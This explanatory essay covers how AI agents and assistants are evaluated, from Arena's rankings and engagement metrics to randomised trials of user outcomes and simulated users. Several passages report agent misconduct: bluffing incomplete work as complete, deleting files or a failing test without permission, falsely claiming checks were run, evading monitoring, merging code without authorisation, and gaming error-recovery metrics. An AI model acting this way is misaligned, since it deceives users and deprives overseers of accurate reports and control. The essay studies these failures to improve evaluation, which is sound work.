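An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task in several steps. Judging its work can take a user much longer than comparing two short answers. Arena therefore ranks agents by giving each session a randomly chosen model and recording what happens as people write software, research a topic or prepare documents, rather than by asking for votes between pairs. In one week, people gave these agents 160,480 tasks.

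Arena launched the ranking with five measures:

| Measure | What counts as success | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The last button the user clicks for the task is "approve" | The user |
| Praise and complaint | The user praises the work more often than they complain | The user's messages |
| Steerability | The user corrects the agent and accepts the fix | The user's reaction |
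| Recovery from errors | After a failed command, the agent soon runs one that works | The computer's output |
| Invented tools | The agent never calls a tool that doesn't exist | The record of tool calls |

On each measure, Arena defines a model's effect as its average result minus the average across all models. If users approved 70% of one model's tasks and the average was 62%, the model's effect would be +8 percentage points. Arena averages the effects on the five measures to get the overall ranking. It assigns models at random, so a model can't score higher just by attracting easier tasks or more patient users.

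Random assignment doesn't correct for who clicks, however, because people decide whether to click after seeing the agent's work. Steerability has a similar problem because it counts only the tasks where an agent needed correcting, so an agent that gets all the easy tasks right the first time is judged only on hard ones. Suppose one agent needs correcting on 10 tasks out of 100 and fixes 5, while another needs correcting on 40 and fixes 28. The second agent scores higher, at 70% compared with 50%, but leaves 12 tasks wrong instead of 5.

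Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, four days after Arena updated its definitions, covers 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models. It lists task completion, praise and complaint, steerability and the reliability of commands. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index by 107 points but was eight points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 on task completion, so its overall lead must come from the other measures. A typical coding task cost $33.11 with Fable and $8.38 with Sonnet, both at their highest settings. A user who cares only about task completion therefore has little reason here to pay about four times as much for Fable.

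Users can also approve work that an agent never did. Arena calls it "bluffing" when an agent presents incomplete work as complete though it could have pointed out what was missing. A user who believes the agent may well click "approve" and thank it, which would raise its scores for success and praise.

In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which measures how closely agents follow people's intentions. It compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the top scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. But even leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they had never run.

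An evaluator can identify a false claim of this kind by comparing the agent's report with the record of its actions. It can be harder to decide whether an action was authorised. If someone asks an agent to "tidy up this folder", the record shows which files it deleted, but only the user knows whether they meant to allow those deletions. An evaluator who never asks the user has to judge what a reasonable person would have meant.

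Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent deleted a software test that it had failed to convert, then reported with a tick that it had converted the whole set. Severe evasion of monitoring was about as common, and some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation. At a rate of 2%, a company whose users run 10,000 sessions a day would have about 200 seriously misleading reports daily, many of which users might never notice.

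Users' approval is also the wrong measure when the request is harmful, since a fraudster would approve of an agent that helped with fraud. Arena's first safety ranking of agents, published on 3 December 2026, therefore uses real users' requests but not their verdicts. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena chose 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one to 15 open-weight models five times. The models worked in an isolated environment, and other models judged whether they had helped.

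The agents complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Over five attempts, an average of 28.8% of requests succeeded at least once. Agents that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, and those that first replied in words complied 2.1% of the time. In some runs, an agent acted on the request before refusing it, so an evaluator who read only the final message would have missed the harm.

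### Engagement and benefit

Engagement is how much people use or respond to a product, measured by messages, time spent, votes or return visits. It can rise because the product is useful, or because it is entertaining, flattering or slow to solve the user's problem. If one assistant answers a tenant's question in two messages and another takes twelve, the second has six times the engagement when measured by messages.

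Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots for entertainment, trained a reward model on signs of engagement in users' conversations and used it to reject low-scoring replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) reports tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, in which conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. Longer conversations may be what people want from an entertainment app, but conversation length and retention don't measure whether the chatbot made people lonelier or caused them to lose sleep.

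Language models are also poor at judging what people will engage with. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked the answers to each question by votes and divided them into four levels of engagement. Then they asked language models to write an answer for each level and compared how the models' and people's answers changed across levels.

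When aiming for more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Among people's answers, those with more emotional appeal or memorable expression tended to get more votes, and those with more explicit reasoning slightly fewer. A predictor of engagement trained on the models' answers did no better than guessing on people's answers. Its predictions correlated with actual engagement at between −0.10 and −0.04 for all four model families.

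The researchers then had models rewrite passages that explained too much. This narrowed the measured gap by 54.4% on average, and people preferred the rewritten answers to comparable real ones 67.4% of the time. That may be useful to someone writing for a forum, but most of the people who vote there didn't ask the question. A vivid story about a terrible landlord could get more votes than an answer giving the legal deadline, even though the tenant needs the deadline. Explicit reasoning can also help a careful reader find a mistake, even though it wins few votes.

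### Measures that are hard to game

A measure resists optimisation when the easiest way to improve it is to help the user. Most of the measures here have an easier way:

| Measure | How to improve it without helping | A version that is harder to game |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings | Agree with people | Ask a random sample whether the problem was solved |
| Repeated requests | Sound certain | Check a sample of the answers for errors |
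| Accepted suggestions | Suggest only the obvious | Count the accepted work still in use a month later |
| Return visits | Leave part of the task for tomorrow | Ask returning users how their last task turned out |
| Recovery from errors | Run a harmless command after a failed one | Check whether the original task now works |

Praise in conversation can be gamed in the same way as thumbs ratings, which OpenAI thought had probably made the flattering GPT-4o update worse. Measures that a computer records can be gamed too. Arena originally counted an agent's attempts to recover from an error until the next command that ran without an error. An agent trained on that count could learn to list the files in a folder after every failure, which would end the count without solving the problem.

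Measuring whether the assistant solved users' problems takes more effort than collecting thumbs ratings, because somebody has to check the work or wait for a result. Companies can do it for a small random sample of conversations and keep that sample out of training. If thumbs ratings rise while the share of solved problems in the sample stays flat, the company has probably trained the assistant to please people without helping them more.

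Return visits are hardest to game where users often learn how things turned out and can easily leave. A programmer whose code keeps breaking will soon try another assistant, but someone who gets bad advice about a quarrel may keep using the same one because they don't learn that the advice was bad.

Whether the landlord paid is even harder to game, but it doesn't show how much the assistant contributed. Tenants who ask for advice may be more determined than those who don't, and some landlords would have paid anyway. To isolate the assistant's effect, researchers have to choose at random who gets it and compare the outcomes of the two groups.

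## Experiments on what users achieve

Researchers can estimate how much a language model helps people by randomly assigning them to use one model, another model or none, then scoring their results without asking what they thought of the help. For example, if 60% of tenants given an assistant recover their deposits, compared with 50% of those without one, the best estimate of the assistant's effect is 10 percentage points.

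Researchers normally count all participants in the group they were assigned to, including those who barely used the model. If researchers dropped the tenants who gave up on a confusing assistant, the remaining tenants would be more patient or have easier cases than the comparison group, and the assistant would look better than it is.

A comparison group without a model can show whether people would have done better with a search engine or on their own. Votes between two models' answers can't show this, though they may show which one people like more. The experiment's result also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use, because most tools look more useful compared with nothing than with a web search.

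### Choosing an outcome

| Outcome | How researchers score it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Check the result against an answer key or run software tests | Tasks with no single right result |
| Time | Record how long people take to finish a set task | Differences in effort and in the quality of the work |
| Quality of decision | Compare people's choices with those of experts | Whether people would act on their choice |
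| Later unaided performance | Test people after taking the model away | The benefit to people who will always have the model |

How much a tool appears to help can depend heavily on which outcome is measured. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on research by MIT and the Wharton School that used data from more than 100,000 software developers. With AI agents that edit code alongside them, developers produced 741% more lines of code but released only 20% more software. This was not a randomised trial, so the developers who adopted agents may have differed from the rest.

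### Programmers' ratings and their speed

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether programmers work faster with the models they prefer. The 243 participants, most of them computer science students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Each person worked with one of seven models or with none. Some models suggested code as people typed, and others answered questions in a chat window. A task counted as complete when the code passed its tests.

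These are the results for three kinds of model, averaged over both forms of help except where only one applies:

| | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task, compared with no model | +10 seconds | −64 seconds | −78 seconds |
| Typed suggestions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Chat replies from which people copied code | 29% | 27% | 35% |
| Helpfulness rating out of 10 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

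Ranking the models by preference score would have correctly put GPT-3.5 first but put the wrong CodeLlama model ahead of the other. People were faster with the 34-billion-parameter version, yet rated it lower and accepted fewer of its suggestions. They complained that it suggested irrelevant code, sometimes in the wrong programming language, and its chat replies took about 10 seconds instead of 5, which may explain the lower ratings and acceptance.

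How long people kept a suggestion was a better guide to a model's usefulness than whether they accepted it. Code from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 was more likely than code from CodeLlama-7b to remain a minute later, which is consistent with how long people took to finish tasks. People also rated chat higher than autocomplete, although they performed about equally well with both.

The groups were small, with roughly 25 to 35 people per model. Only GPT-3.5's time saving was statistically significant, and no model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance. Participants also couldn't search the web, which probably made the models look more useful than they would be at work. All the models are now obsolete, so the trial is better evidence about ratings than about how much a current assistant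 would help.

### Good answers that people could not use

People can consult a model that is able to answer their question correctly and still end up no better informed. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in medical scenarios, such as having a sudden, severe headache during a film. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

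Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or else whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly web search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
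| Model's side of a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People without a model were better at naming a relevant condition. Their odds of success were 1.76 times those of people with models, so if a third of the people with models succeeded, about 47% of those without did. The two groups were about equally good at choosing a course of action. People with models chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

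Information was lost in both directions between people and models. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the person's first message left out details the model needed. The person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models' responses were also inconsistent. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but the model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

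People then had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people listed afterwards, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

A preference score would not have revealed the problem. An expert comparing the models' answers to the full scenarios would have found a relevant condition in nearly every answer. Votes from the participants might have shown which model they liked best, but not that they would have named more conditions without a model. Examination questions would not have revealed the problem either. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

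The participants were not ill, and each earned £2.25, so they may have tried less hard than someone in pain would. The scenarios also covered common conditions, which people can often recognise without help. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher test scores will improve users' results or only widen the gap between the two.

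### Feeling faster

Even people who finish a task successfully can misjudge how much a model helped. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models.

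Assigning tasks instead of people to the two conditions meant that each developer worked both with and without AI. This removed much of the variation due to skill, which could otherwise have hidden the effect in a trial with so few people.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
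| Developers' impression afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, though the developers thought it took 80. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in time runs from 2% to 39%. The developers' overall impression contradicted the times they had themselves reported for each task.

Several features of the setting probably contributed to the slowdown. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had knowledge of many unwritten rules that the models lacked. They accepted less than 44% of the code the AI generated, and most said they had to make major changes to it. They were free to work without AI, so their optimism may have led them to use it even when it slowed them down. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial at Google,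 found the opposite effect. It gave 96 engineers the same complex task, and AI reduced the time they took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Google set the task, so the engineers were not working on their own projects.

If METR had asked its developers whether AI made them faster, their answer would have been wrong. They could still reasonably have preferred working with AI overall, because some said it took less effort, and a person may accept a longer task to end the day less tired. But an evaluator who takes that preference as evidence that AI made them faster will be mistaken.

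### METR's later estimates

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with better AI tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

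Suppose AI halves the time for 50 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back 25 of the tasks where AI helps, the trial will measure a saving of only 17%. The actual effect was therefore probably larger than METR's estimates, though nobody knows by how much. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made them less willing to work without AI. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so it was unclear how much time to count.

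In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. It therefore seems that developers could predict to some extent which tasks AI would speed up, even though the first trial had shown that they could badly misjudge its overall effect.

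Surveys cost much less than trials but rely on users' own estimates of AI's overall effect. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed can rise more than value because people take on tasks that AI has made easy, such as building an interactive dashboard that their project didn't really need. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

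Records of people's work don't settle the matter either. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that seven of its staff worked 1.5 to 13 times faster on tasks done with an agent, but treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true benefit. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could produce. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

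### After the model is taken away

Researchers can only test whether a model has helped someone learn by testing that person without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). During maths practice, one group used GPT Base, an ordinary chat assistant built on GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only traditional resources such as the textbook. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

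| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +48% | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | +127% | About the same |

According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the vast majority of GPT Base's users simply asked it for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. They copied these answers without fully understanding them and were unprepared for similar problems in the exam.

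Students who want the answer would probably vote for the assistant that gives it to them, so a preference score taken during practice could easily have put GPT Base first. Practice results, though objective, could also have been misleading. They correctly put GPT Tutor ahead of GPT Base, but they put students without AI last, and on the exam those students did as well as the GPT Tutor group and better than the GPT Base group. For a school, the exam is the outcome that matters. Someone who needs a calculation done only once might reasonably care only about the practice score.

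GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both its hints and the teachers' input, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so students who copy from them would get higher practice scores. They wouldn't necessarily do better in the exam, because copying even a correct solution means not practising.

Adults at work show a similar pattern, though without the harm. In *Generative AI and the temporary upskilling of knowledge workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues (2026) gave data science tasks to 573 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who had no background in the subject. Those with GPT-4 did better on all three kinds of task than those with web search, but showed no sign of retaining the knowledge afterwards. They also came to think more highly of AI's abilities, and were more likely than the others to expect GPT-4 to solve problems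 that it couldn't. Some of the researchers work for Boston Consulting Group or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4.

### Why trials are rare

By the end of 2026, nearly all the detailed results were for models people no longer used. One exception is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours of working time to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

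This design avoids the main problem with METR's second trial, because nobody has to work without AI and nobody can hold back a task. But the speed-up is relative to Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI. The speed-up also comes from a single task that suits AI well, since a computer can immediately measure whether a change made the script faster.

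Trials with experts are expensive. METR's first trial took about 490 hours of developers' time, which at $150 an hour comes to roughly $74,000, excluding the cost of staff to run it. Trials with members of the public cost much less. Bean and colleagues paid their participants about £2,900 in total, but each participant spent only a few minutes responding to an imagined illness. METR expects trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because people in the condition without AI will have to do more extra work.

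Detecting small differences also requires many people. If an assistant raises the share of tenants who recover their deposits from 50% to 60%, researchers need about 385 tenants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance. To detect the difference between two assistants with success rates of 60% and 62%, they need about 9,300 in each group. A fairly small trial can therefore show that a model helps a lot, but choosing between two good models takes a very large one.

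Newer models have often replaced the ones tested by the time results appear. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. METR's pilot was much quicker, but Fable 5.2 already ranked first on Arena's coding index eight days before METR published its results for Fable 5.

Researchers can save time by reusing the same tasks and software and adding a group of participants for each new model. Mozannar and colleagues released their platform for this purpose, and added GPT-4o to their own trial after the model came out. But the new participants were not assigned at random alongside the earlier ones, so differences in who signed up could affect the comparison. Retesting an older model with a small new group each time would reveal such differences.

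### Simulated users

A language model can play the user at lower cost. Bean and colleagues tested this by repeating their experiment with 300 simulated conversations. In each, one model played the patient, consulted another model, and then answered the same two questions as the human participants.

| | Simulated patients | People using the same models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
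| Chose the right course of action | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The simulated results barely showed which scenarios cause trouble for people. If the simulation had been too optimistic by the same amount everywhere, a scenario in which simulated patients did 30 points better than in another would also be one in which people did 30 points better. For the course of action, people did about 10 points better with GPT-4o, 9 with Llama 3 and 6 with Command R+, and only the GPT-4o figure was clearly above zero. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and human results.

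The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, they chose the right course of action in either all ten runs or none. Real people leave out different symptoms and interpret the same reply differently, so even when most fail, a few usually succeed.

In PRISM-X, by contrast, simulated users closely matched people's average ratings of four models, though they often failed to identify an individual's favourite. The results may differ because rating an answer requires only an opinion of the text, while a medical conversation also depends on what a person thinks to mention and remembers afterwards, both of which are easy for a language model that has just read the scenario.

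The simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' study ran on models from the same period as the assistants, and newer models may imitate people better. Mozannar and colleagues suggest checking that a simulator reproduces the results of a trial with real people before anyone relies on it. To match their own data, a simulated programmer would have to work faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b, yet accept fewer of the larger model's suggestions. Passing such a test on short coding tasks would be little evidence that a simulator works for medical advice, so each kind of use needs its own trial with people first.

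Simulated conversations can still expose faults that don't depend on realistic users, such as opposite advice in response to nearly identical messages. A developer could fix those before paying for a trial. But simulation is poorly suited to the group without a model. A language model playing a tenant who has no assistant would still know much of housing law, so researchers would have to tell it what an ordinary tenant doesn't know, which they would need real tenants to find out.
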